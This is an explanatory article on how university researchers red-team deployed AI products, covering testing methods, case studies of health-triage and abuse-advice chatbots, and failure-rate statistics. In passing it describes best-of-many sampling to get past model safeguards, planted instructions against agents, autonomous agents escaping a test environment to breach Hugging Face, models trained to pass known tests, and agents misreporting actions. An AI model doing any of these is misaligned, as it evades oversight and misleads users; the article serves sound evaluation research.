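# How university researchers test AI products in public use, and whether publishing the results changes developers and regulators

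## What is academic red-teaming of a deployed AI system?

Red-teaming is a form of safety testing in which people deliberately try to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its flaws. In academic red-teaming of a deployed system, university researchers do this to a product the public is already using, then publish what they find. They usually work without the developer's help, and often without its permission.

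In an invented example, a company sells a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and promises in its published policy that the chatbot will refer anyone who mentions a pregnancy to a doctor or pharmacist. A pharmacist, a linguist and two computer scientists at a university buy ordinary subscriptions. They write 200 questions that mention a pregnancy, some openly and some in passing, and ask the chatbot each one in English and in Tagalog. Two pharmacists then read every reply. The referral is missing from 8 of the English replies and 58 of the Tagalog ones, so the failure rates (the share of attempts that produced the bad behaviour) are 4% and 29%. The team writes to the company, waits for a period it has announced in advance, and then publishes the results.

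The company didn't choose the subject or pay for the work, and it couldn't hold back the paper. The four testers were therefore independent researchers, meaning people who don't work for the system's developer as employees or contractors. Companies also recruit academics, and a professor who tests an unreleased model under contract to its developer is an invited tester for that job.

The four tested a deployed system, meaning a whole product that customers can already use, including its model, instructions, filters and interface. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model, which is only the trained neural network, from a system, which results once somebody builds that model into something larger. The distinction affects how much a finding covers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common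 way to report AI flaws, uses Anthropic's Claude as its example. The name "Claude" covers several model families and versions, an extended-thinking mode, and access through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. To fix a fault, a developer needs to know which of these the tester used, and in what country.

### Who else tests AI systems

Developers test their own products. Microsoft's in-house team had tested more than 100 by the time it published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The team attacks whole products as a real adversary would, which goes beyond standard tests of the model alone. Employees know how the technology works and have secure jobs, but they may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaking a non-disclosure agreement, as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues in Microsoft's own research division point out in *AI red-teaming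 is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024).

Companies also invite outsiders to test systems before release, as OpenAI has done since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's staff generally make the first decisions about what to examine, and they choose the testers, the version of the model and the format of the findings. Under the terms of its *Red Teaming Network* (2023), OpenAI paid members for their time, which might be as little as five hours a year, and they worked under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI published many of the findings itself, in the documents that accompany its new models.

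Governments have entered the field more recently. In the United States the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, and it had run more than 40 evaluations when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier. Developers supply some versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements, according to NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, cover models both before and after release. They are voluntary, and the centre's newer page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, puts the emphasis on risks to national security. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests before and after release. It shares its findings with the companies, but 

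The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps some of its methods unpublished because the work is sensitive. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute and the companies use the results to strengthen safeguards.

A formal audit is an assessment against set criteria, usually with the developer's cooperation and some inside access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want such assessments to cover the safety and security practices of whole companies. The meaning of "third-party" auditor varies between papers. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, apply the term to a non-profit that Facebook engaged to study the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar, while *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves it for organisations with no contract with the developer. Raji and colleagues add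 that work by academics and journalists does not conventionally count as auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) takes the same view, arguing that these outsiders lack adequate access.

However, access can come with tight conditions. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

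| Kind of testing | Who chooses the target | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic red-teaming | The researchers | Universities and grants | Usually what any customer gets | The researchers |
| Internal testing | The developer | The developer | Potentially everything | The developer |
| Invited testing before release | The developer, with advice from testers | The developer | Unreleased versions the developer selects | Mostly the developer |
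| Government testing | The agency, by agreement with the developer | The public | Released and unreleased versions, some with reduced safeguards | The agency, within security limits |
| Formal audit | A law, a contract or the developer | Often the audited company | Records and some inside access | Depends on the law or contract |

### Two ancestors

Red teaming began in the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues connect it with the Soviet Union, which American red teams represented in Cold War exercises. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems, and private organisations later hired specialists to attack their defences. The target's owner had asked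 for the attack, and NIST's glossary of security terms includes this permission in its definition of a *red team* as a group "authorized and organized" to imitate an adversary.

Academic red-teaming also derives from the audit study, a field experiment that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. A later version sends employers pairs of equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and counts the replies. The method works only if the people under study do not know about it, so researchers do not obtain informed consent and justify this by the importance of the question. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to platforms such as Google and YouTube. The paper noted that this would change the method's aim, because a housing study estimated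 discrimination across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas a study of an algorithm would usually single out one company.

University researchers who test chatbots act as adversaries, as a red team does, but usually without an invitation from the developer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses "red teaming" for outsiders' tests of publicly released systems, as distinct from tests by internal teams and tests before release.

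### A stretched word

Computer security is mainly about protecting an organisation from intruders, but an AI product can do damage when nobody is attacking it. A user may draw out a hateful or false answer by accident, for example by asking about a medicine in Tagalog. AI red teams therefore look for bias, bad advice and harm to mental health as well as security holes, and they often use the product as an ordinary customer would. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* defines red teaming broadly, to include "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats".

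Critics think the term now covers too much. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, most of them by companies, and found no agreement on scope, method or what counted as success. Some exercises focused on a specific concern, such as national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to whatever behaviour was easiest to provoke. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be useful, but conclude that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) also differed: one described simulating hackers, another compared red teams to security guards, and a third worked from a fixed list of keywords. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which favours public red-teaming, concedes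 that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, described AI red-teaming as often taking place "in collaboration with developers of AI", which makes university teams that test without an invitation an exception. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red-teaming traditionally produced descriptions of how a system could fail, but researchers increasingly use it to produce success rates for ranking systems.

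In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) propose returning AI red-teaming to computer security, which has formal rules of engagement and established routes for reporting faults. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, and none of the security papers reported exploiting an AI component. Opponents reply that AI differs so much from other software that the old structure would get in the way. Majumdar and colleagues object that most testers examine the model and neglect the product and people around it. Both criticisms can be true, because testers now look for more kinds of harm but still mostly test the model alone. Testing a deployed system partly addresses Majumdar's criticism. The practical way to address the first is for each study to state exactly which system it tested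 and what it counted as failure.

### Flaw, incident, hazard, vulnerability

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues use "flaw" as the broadest term, for a condition or behaviour that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not harm has occurred. The missing referral in Tagalog is a flaw even if no customer has yet asked in that language. An incident is an actual event, such as a pregnant customer following the chatbot's reply, taking the wrong drug and falling ill.

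*FLARE-AI* defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use "hazard", and would apply it if the company launched its chatbot in Manila after checking the referral rule only in English. Security specialists use "vulnerability" for problems such as a weakness that would let an intruder read other customers' questions. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines a hazard as an event that could have done harm. It counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred, while *FLARE-AI* also includes policy violations.

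A red-team study mostly finds flaws in a system rather than harm to its users, because the testers ask the questions and nobody acts on the answers. The 29% in the hypothetical case therefore doesn't estimate how many customers the chatbot has hurt.

### The case for outsiders and the case for insiders

Outsiders know things that a company's staff may not. Gillespie and colleagues observe that employee testers often have little training in languages, law or history, and outside researchers have found weaknesses in released models involving less widely resourced languages. Outsiders also ask questions that institutions have overlooked. Raji and colleagues report that the US government's regular test of face-recognition products did not measure differences between demographic groups before 2019. It emerged only after an outside study, *Gender Shades*, that some groups were up to 100 times more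 likely than white men to be misidentified.

The other argument for academic red-teaming is independence. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, value external testers because they reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest", but testers whom the company selects and pays can reduce them only partly. Raji and colleagues cite Google, which dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. A university team can publish such criticism, but it risks having the developer close its accounts. Researchers have therefore campaigned for a safe harbor, a promise of protection for good-faith testing. According to a post by the campaign's organisers at the Knight First Amendment Institute, only a fairly small group selected by the companies had legal authorisation to test deployed models in 2024.

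Developers have good reasons to use their own testers. These testers can examine a model before anyone adds safeguards, to learn what it can do. They can also find problems before the public is exposed to them. For example, testers invited by OpenAI found a way past DALL-E's defences against sexual images, and the company strengthened those defences before deployment. A university team that starts after release would have found the same gap when customers were already using the product.

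Some details are too dangerous to publish. A company can keep them in-house, while academics rely on coordinated disclosure, telling the developer privately and publishing later. But anyone who can withhold dangerous details can also withhold embarrassing results, and outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened. The public saw specific examples of failures from only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied.

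## How do outsiders test a product they cannot see inside?

University researchers who test a chatbot usually have only black-box access, which means they can enter prompts and read the replies but cannot examine the system that produces them.

Two studies from 2026 show how much depends on the design of the test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested a consumer feature that OpenAI had launched that January on triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) asked four chatbots questions on behalf of people whose partners control or spy on them through phones, accounts and trackers. New York University's Tandon engineering school led the second study.

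### Choosing the harm, the product and the user

A study starts with a harm to look for and a rule that the product would break by causing it. For ChatGPT Health, the harm was that a patient who needed emergency care would stay at home. OpenAI had said the feature would recommend how urgently to see a clinician, and the researchers judged its recommendations against medical guidelines. One referee, whose report appears in the journal's *Peer Review File*, thought it unclear whether OpenAI had meant the feature for true emergencies. The researchers answered that nothing stops users from asking it about emergencies, and that OpenAI's own medical test, HealthBench, includes them. Testers can expect this kind of objection when they choose a standard the company never accepted, but if they test only the company's own promises, they will miss any harm it hasn't thought of.

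Prakash and colleagues took their criteria from earlier research: accuracy, completeness, safety, and whether a survivor could act on the advice. On their website, NYU's *AI advice in the real world*, they propose a central question for evaluators: "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" For example, changing a shared password is normally sensible, but it can alert an abusive partner and provoke retaliation.

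Researchers must then choose which product and version to test. Prakash and colleagues tested two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth, so a survivor might well use it. The general models were the latest of their type when the study began, but they are old now. The researchers concede that models with more advanced reasoning might do better, but argue that many survivors use free versions. Ramaswamy and colleagues, by contrast, ran their main test two days after ChatGPT Health's launch and published within seven weeks of it.

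Researchers must also decide who their test messages should appear to come from. In most health studies, they write as the patient, which leaves out people too ill or confused to open a chatbot. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) therefore included messages written as if by someone describing another person's condition.

### Writing the test cases

To test ChatGPT Health, clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as laboratory results. Three physicians independently assigned each of the 60 cases to one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Their assignments agreed closely. They accepted only one level in half of the cases, and either of two neighbouring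 levels in the other half.

Cases like these have an agreed answer, and the researchers can change one fact at a time. But patients ramble, leave things out and get things wrong. A referee complained that nobody had checked the cases against messages from real consumers.

Prakash and colleagues looked for questions that survivors had asked. They took 431 from earlier research, some in survivors' own words and others adapted from researchers' descriptions of abuse, and added 752 from Reddit and Quora. They kept the 385 that involved an intimate partner and abuse through technology, and that asked for technical help. From these they drew 193 questions covering 17 types of abuse and 28 means of committing it, from spyware to shared phone plans. Of the 193, 54 read as though an abuser might have written them, and the researchers analysed those separately.

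The questions are more realistic than a doctor's tidy summary, but their right answers take more work to find. The researchers wanted every kind of abuse represented, so rare kinds make up a larger share of the sample than of real cases. The failure rates therefore don't estimate how often a typical survivor gets bad advice.

The Stanford-led *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) compared the replies of models such as GPT-4o with good clinical practice to examine whether chatbots could replace therapists. A therapist should not stigmatise people with a mental illness or encourage a delusion. The models did both, and larger and newer ones did no better. This approach suits therapy because a case has many acceptable replies and it is easier to agree on what a therapist must never do, but it cannot show whether a patient would have recovered.

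### Running the test

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a single reply proves little. Before they start, researchers should decide how many times to ask each question, or they will be tempted to stop when the result looks dramatic.

Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health 60 cases in 16 versions each, which produced 960 replies. The versions differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as poor insurance, and whether the case included a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that the problem was nothing serious. This design lets researchers test several factors at once. In the cases with two acceptable levels, the recommendation shifted in 13% of replies with a misleading remark and 3% of those without. Race and sex had no significant effect, although the study was too small to rule one out. The drawback is that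 a variation with no effect is little more than a repeat of the same case, and a referee objected that the researchers hadn't truly tested the product 960 times.

According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, five team members ran the queries from separate computers over three days. They opened a new conversation for each query so that earlier messages would not affect the reply, and they recorded the dates, region and model. They also published every case and reply, which critics later used to work out where the headline figure came from.

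The chatbots Ruth and Aimee have no interface for automated queries, so Prakash and colleagues typed all 193 questions into each by hand. The chatbots sometimes opened with standard questions. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers supplied answers in advance and told the chatbots to skip these questions. A real survivor would have gone through them and might have got better advice.

Both teams graded the first reply to a single message. eWeek's *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* describes an investigation in which researchers posed as troubled teenagers and moved gradually from distress towards planning an attack. The chatbots often became more dangerous as the conversation went on, which a test of first replies would have missed. But long conversations are harder to repeat, because the tester's second message depends on the chatbot's first answer. A fixed script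 solves this problem but makes the conversation somewhat less realistic.

### Grading the survivors' chatbots

Someone then has to decide which replies count as failures. In the NYU study, two researchers did this. For each question, they first agreed on an average of about three sources to trust, such as organisations that support survivors or the manufacturer of a device. They then rated each reply's accuracy and completeness on three levels and marked it safe or unsafe.

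As a check, both graders separately graded the same 30 replies. They agreed well on completeness and safety. They agreed perfectly on accuracy, but only because each judged all 30 replies completely accurate. The trial run therefore did not test whether they would spot the same mistakes, which mattered in the full study, where the share of replies marked down for accuracy ranged from 44% for GPT-4o to 62% for Ruth. The graders reduced this problem by reviewing each other's grades afterwards.

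The researchers graded GPT-4o on all 139 questions that seemed to come from victims, and each of the other chatbots on 43 of them. Of the 268 replies, 86% fell short on accuracy, completeness or safety. The share marked unsafe was lowest for GPT-4o, at 54%, and highest for Aimee, at 74%, even though Aimee was built for survivors. The chatbots wrongly recommended a VPN 21 times. A VPN hides a user's internet address but does nothing about spyware already on the phone. Some chatbots suggested GPS jammers, which are illegal in the United States. When the question seemed to come from an abuser, Ruth and Aimee answered two times out of three.

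The most common safety faults were missing warnings, for example that changing settings might provoke the abuser or that a confrontation might cause the survivor to lose evidence. Most of the replies rated unsafe were thus ordinary security advice without a warning that these users need. Leaving out the warning is a real flaw, but a reader who sees "74% unsafe" may imagine something worse.

For the fourth criterion, 114 survivors rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how hard it would be to follow. Aimee got the highest average score for confidence, although the experts had marked its replies unsafe most often. Survivors know what they could manage at home but may not recognize wrong advice. If the researchers had used only one of these groups as graders, they would have come to a different view of Aimee.

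### What the ChatGPT Health figure measured

Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided most of this work by having the chatbot answer in a form they could grade directly. In every message, they asked for a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence score. They told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

The product did best on cases of intermediate urgency. Among cases with one correct answer, it was right in 93% of replies about patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of replies about patients who should see one within two days. It recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of replies about people who could have stayed at home. In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital at once.

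The 52% error rate attracted wide attention, but it comes from four cases covering two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 replies. If the two sets were pooled, the error rate would be 17%. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither can be taken as the product's overall rate of missed emergencies.

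OpenAI welcomed independent research but told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the product. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, also thinks that real-world triage will be the decisive test for such tools. The journal's editors had asked for data on actual use, which the researchers did not have. The researchers consider their test lenient, because a product that fails when given a clear and complete description is unlikely to do better with a muddled one.

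Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, because a real patient can answer follow-up questions. They suspected that requiring a single-letter answer was causing some of the errors, so they gave the published cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in several formats. On the four emergency cases, the models chose too low a level in 17% of replies to the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's language, the rate was 50% when the models could answer in prose and 21% when they had to answer with one letter.

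The 50% error rate is less alarming than it looks, because every reply marked wrong recommended getting care the same day, often with an instruction to go straight to hospital if a blood reading was high. The four-level scale has nothing between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the graders, two AI models, put this advice in the less urgent category. Format can also push results the other way. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 prose replies, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. The same team had earlier argued from such results that natural conversation restores a model's performance, but they dropped that general claim after the larger test.

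Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region. Their work narrows the original finding but does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. In January 2026, when ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter, it usually told a patient with a worsening asthma attack to see a doctor within two days. The original study's three physicians consider that a dangerous mistake, but the physician who checked results for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the case required the emergency department.

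*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on questions about breathing problems, allowed for such disagreement. It let graders accept a second urgency level as reasonable or record that a reply gave no clear recommendation. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 high-risk replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The cases differ from those in the earlier study, so the lower figures don't prove that chatbots have improved.

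### Checking the surprises

One of the ChatGPT Health cases described a patient with suicidal thoughts. The product can display a banner that links to a crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message contained only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. This difference suggests that laboratory results switch off the safeguard, but does not prove it.

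A referee asked whether this held for more than one case, and the researchers wrote five further scenarios. The pattern did not hold. In one new scenario the banner appeared more often with laboratory results, and across all seven scenarios on suicidal thoughts it never appeared in 10 of the 14 versions. The researchers now concluded that the banner was unpredictable rather than suppressed, and the evidence supports this well.

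They also say that the banner appeared more often for patients who had not identified a method of suicide (20%, by their own counts) than for those who had (17%). This claim is much less secure, because the difference is small and 39 of the banner's 41 appearances came from two scenarios.

Researchers cannot replace this kind of check by asking the chatbot how sure it is. In the psychiatric triage study of 15 chatbots, about 96% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 replies that underestimated an emergency.

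Researchers also need to check automated grading by hand. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave a physician 24 replies, chosen to include many that the two AI graders had graded differently. The physician usually interpreted a reply the same way as at least one of the graders, but often disagreed with the benchmark about what the patient should do. Better graders wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, because it was about which answers the benchmark should count as correct.

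### Testing the model or the product

Many academic studies test the underlying model rather than the product that consumers use. Researchers write a program that sends requests to the model through the developer's programming interface, or API. This is quick and cheap, and it lets them change only the thing they want to study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' comparison of formats would have been impractical to run by hand.

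An app adds a good deal to the model, including hidden instructions that the company puts ahead of whatever the customer types. An API user writes those instructions or leaves them out. Prakash and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a technology expert and advocate who puts the victim's safety first, because general models given simpler prompts had often neglected safety. Few people in distress would think to write such an instruction, so the study may overstate how well the general models perform for them.

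Apps can also have filters that block a reply or add something to it. The crisis banner was part of the ChatGPT Health platform, so testing the model through an API would not have revealed the banner's faults. Some products remember earlier conversations, so a tester's earlier questions may affect later answers. Opening a new conversation doesn't always prevent this, so careful testers turn the memory off or use a fresh account. If an app applies stricter rules to teenagers, testing it from an adult's account cannot show what a teenager would see.

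Finally, companies update their apps without telling anyone. API users can often request a dated version, as Prakash and colleagues did, so others can repeat the test while the developer keeps that version available. With an app, researchers can only record the date and repeat the test later. OpenAI's comment to Pulse that it continuously updates the model applies to any study of a consumer product. Such updates are a reason to retest, but they don't show that a flaw has been fixed.

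The app is the right thing to test for claims about what customers experience. A sensible compromise is to search for flaws through the API, where tests are easy to repeat, and confirm the important ones by hand in the app.

Agents, meaning AI products that act as well as talk, need a different set-up. Suppose the medicines chatbot from the invented example could also reorder a customer's prescriptions. The testers would have to grade it by the pharmacy's records, because it might report an order it never placed, or place one without mentioning it. They would need a dummy customer and a pretend pharmacy, and would have to reset both to the same state before every repeat. They would have to log each step as well as the final message, because one early mistake can change everything that follows.

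An agent also reads emails and web pages that neither the customer nor the company wrote, and a stranger can plant instructions there. Researchers can test for this by planting instructions in their own pages. If they test on a live service, the agent's mistakes may affect people who never agreed to take part, but outsiders may not be able to build a convincing copy of the service to use instead. Keeping the agent inside the copy can also be difficult, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

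### How much access is enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access from three other kinds. The table lists the public app and the API separately, although both are normally black-box.

| Access | What the tester gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public app | The product as a customer sees it | Measuring what users would experience |
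| API | The model, with the tester's own instructions and some settings | Many repeats and controlled comparisons |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Searches for failures that use this information |
| White-box | The model's full internal workings, and the ability to train it further | Stronger automated attacks, study of causes, and a search for hidden abilities |
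| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents and the company's own test results | Tracing a flaw to its origin and choosing better tests |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A chatbot can receive a practically unlimited number of messages, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss unusual failures. The results also depend on how the testers word their questions. A developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Testers with white-box access can find failures far more efficiently, because they can calculate which changes to a message make the model more likely to fail. They can also train the model further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that does not normally show in its answers.

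Another objection is that black-box testers cannot examine the parts of a system separately. Ramaswamy and colleagues could show that the crisis banner appeared unpredictably, but they couldn't tell from outside whether the model, a filter or the interface was the cause. OpenAI could presumably have found out from its own records.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It also stresses that such access works on any kind of model, carries less risk than deeper access, and shows how the system behaves in practice. That last advantage holds only if testers use the same version as customers and access it the same way.

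Whether black-box access is enough depends mostly on the purpose of the test. Black-box testing is much better at proving that a product has a flaw than at proving that it is safe. A tester who asks a chatbot an ordinary question and gets dangerous advice has found a real flaw, whatever the internals look like. But a chatbot that gives good advice a thousand times may still fail on the next question. University red-teamers mostly want to find flaws, while an auditor who certifies a system has to try to show that it is safe. Casper and colleagues are therefore right about auditors, but their argument does little to weaken a study like NYU's.

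They also want every report to state what access the testers had. In later usage, two reports of "black-box testing" may describe very different tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses "black-box" for some tests run with the filters off or on a "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse requests. Brundage and colleagues class access to helpful-only models as outside-the-box.

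Companies worry that deeper access could leak their models. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyze a model without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room under a legal agreement. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders still had highly limited access to model internals, source code and training data in early 2026, and developers decided whether to grant them any access at all.

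### Pretend patients and real testers

Universities require an ethics board to review research on people. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not need approval because their patients were fictional, but Prakash and colleagues needed it to survey survivors of partner abuse. They showed participants only replies that a researcher had screened, and worded the questions to avoid causing distress. To recruit participants without mentioning abuse, they asked 1,133 people about bad experiences with technology and invited the 141 whose answers described abuse by a partner.

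The researchers decided against having survivors discuss their own situations with the chatbots because doing so might have traumatised them again, but that made the study less realistic. This trade-off is common in the field. The more serious the harm, the stronger the case for using a pretend user, which makes it less certain that a real user would have had the same conversation.

Testing how chatbots treat children is the hardest case. Teenagers turn to chatbots for guidance, and 18% of those in a Common Sense Media survey said they talked to them because they "give advice". But nobody could justify sending a real child to find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, so researchers have posed as a teenager in crisis, in work that Education Week (2025) covered. Adults may misjudge how a 13-year-old writes, so it would help to have people who work with teenagers check the messages. Researchers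 should also find out whether the company passes alarming conversations to human staff, who might spend time on an emergency that doesn't exist. Giving a false age may also break the terms of service, and the team could lose its account.

Ethics boards concentrate on participants, but the testers can suffer too. To grade replies, they may spend weeks reading closely about stalking, suicide or sexual abuse. Prakash and colleagues met regularly to discuss the work and its emotional effect, and encouraged team members to take breaks and limit their exposure. Two of them had formal training in supporting abuse survivors. A computer science group new to such a subject may have nobody with that experience, and would do well to recruit someone before it starts collecting replies.

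## What makes a finding credible?

The replies a red team collects can support an existence claim, that a product can fail in a particular way, or a rate claim, that it fails in a particular share of cases. The two need very different evidence, but news coverage often presents an existence claim as a rate claim, and so do some papers.

One genuine failure is enough to show that a product can fail in a particular way. The researchers need the exact input, the whole reply, the date, the version, the type of account, and a reason to regard the reply as a failure. They should also rule out a mistake or a forgery, for example by having a colleague get the same behaviour from another account. The number of tries hardly matters, because even one deletion in 10,000 tasks proves that an agent can delete a customer's files. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of result an "existence proof" and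 aim their criticism of red-teamers' statistics at studies that compare rates.

A claim about a rate needs to specify what it is a share of. Researchers at WashU, a university in St. Louis, ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics over 40 days to study the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results (WashU, 2026). Summaries appeared for 13.7% of the searches. They appeared for nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the rest, which implies that questions made up about 8% of the sample. If half of the searches had been questions, summaries would have appeared for about 37%. The 13.7% figure is sound for searches like the ones the team ran, but applying it to all Google users requires assuming that they search in the same way.

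### What a count can prove

Suppose the team from the invented example asks the medicines chatbot 100 new questions in Cebuano, another Philippine language. Each question mentions a pregnancy, and the referral to a doctor or pharmacist is missing from 12 replies. The best estimate of the failure rate is 12%, but another 100 questions would probably give a slightly different number. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 studies out of 100. For percentages, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

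(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tries, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The chatbot failed 12 of 100 independent tries in Cebuano, which gives an interval of about 7% to 20%. In Tagalog it failed 58 of 200 (23% to 36%), so we can conclude that it does better in Cebuano. But there are too few tries to conclude that it is worse than a competitor with 9 failures in 100.

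If the company then announces a fix, the team might ask 100 new questions and find no failures. The true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a product that fails 3% of the time has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 100. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of questions. The team would need about 300 questions without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Even a 0.1% failure rate may affect a lot of people if the product has millions of users.

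These calculations assume that the researchers didn't choose questions because they had already produced failures. Red-teamers often choose them this way, trying many questions, then keeping and refining the promising ones. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it can't produce a reliable estimate of the failure rate. A team that wants to do both should use the search to learn what to test, then write or sample a new set of questions, fixing their number in advance.

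### One try or fifty

If a product has a 2% chance of failing each time somebody asks a question, the chance of at least one failure in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. One study could therefore correctly report 2% and another 64% for the same product, but the two figures measure different things and are not comparable.

Some published studies have compared success rates that were measured differently. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined research on two automated methods for getting past a model's safeguards, which had reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate was given 392 replies to each harmful request, and it was scored a success if the most promising reply was harmful. The other method was given only one reply. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues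 compare this to a drug trial that measures survival after two years in one group and three years in the other.

They also ran their own experiments on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. Under most settings, the success rate for a single try stayed close to 20%, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose considerably as they made the replies more random. In another experiment, they sent the model 160 undisguised requests and collected 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, the best had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The graders weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of a clever method's apparent power can come from the number of tries.

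The right number of tries depends on the user the researchers have in mind. A pregnant customer will probably ask about a medicine once, so researchers should report the rate per try. A determined attacker can keep trying until the company closes the account and will usually recognise a useful answer, so the rate over many tries is more informative, provided the researchers state the number of tries.

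A reader can't reliably convert one figure into the other. The 64% assumes that every question has the same 2% chance of failure. If one question in 50 always fails and the other 49 never do, the average per try is still 2%, but the share of questions that fail at least once in 50 tries is also 2%. Most products are somewhere between these extremes. The researchers therefore need to publish results for each question as well as the average.

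### Twenty questions are not a thousand

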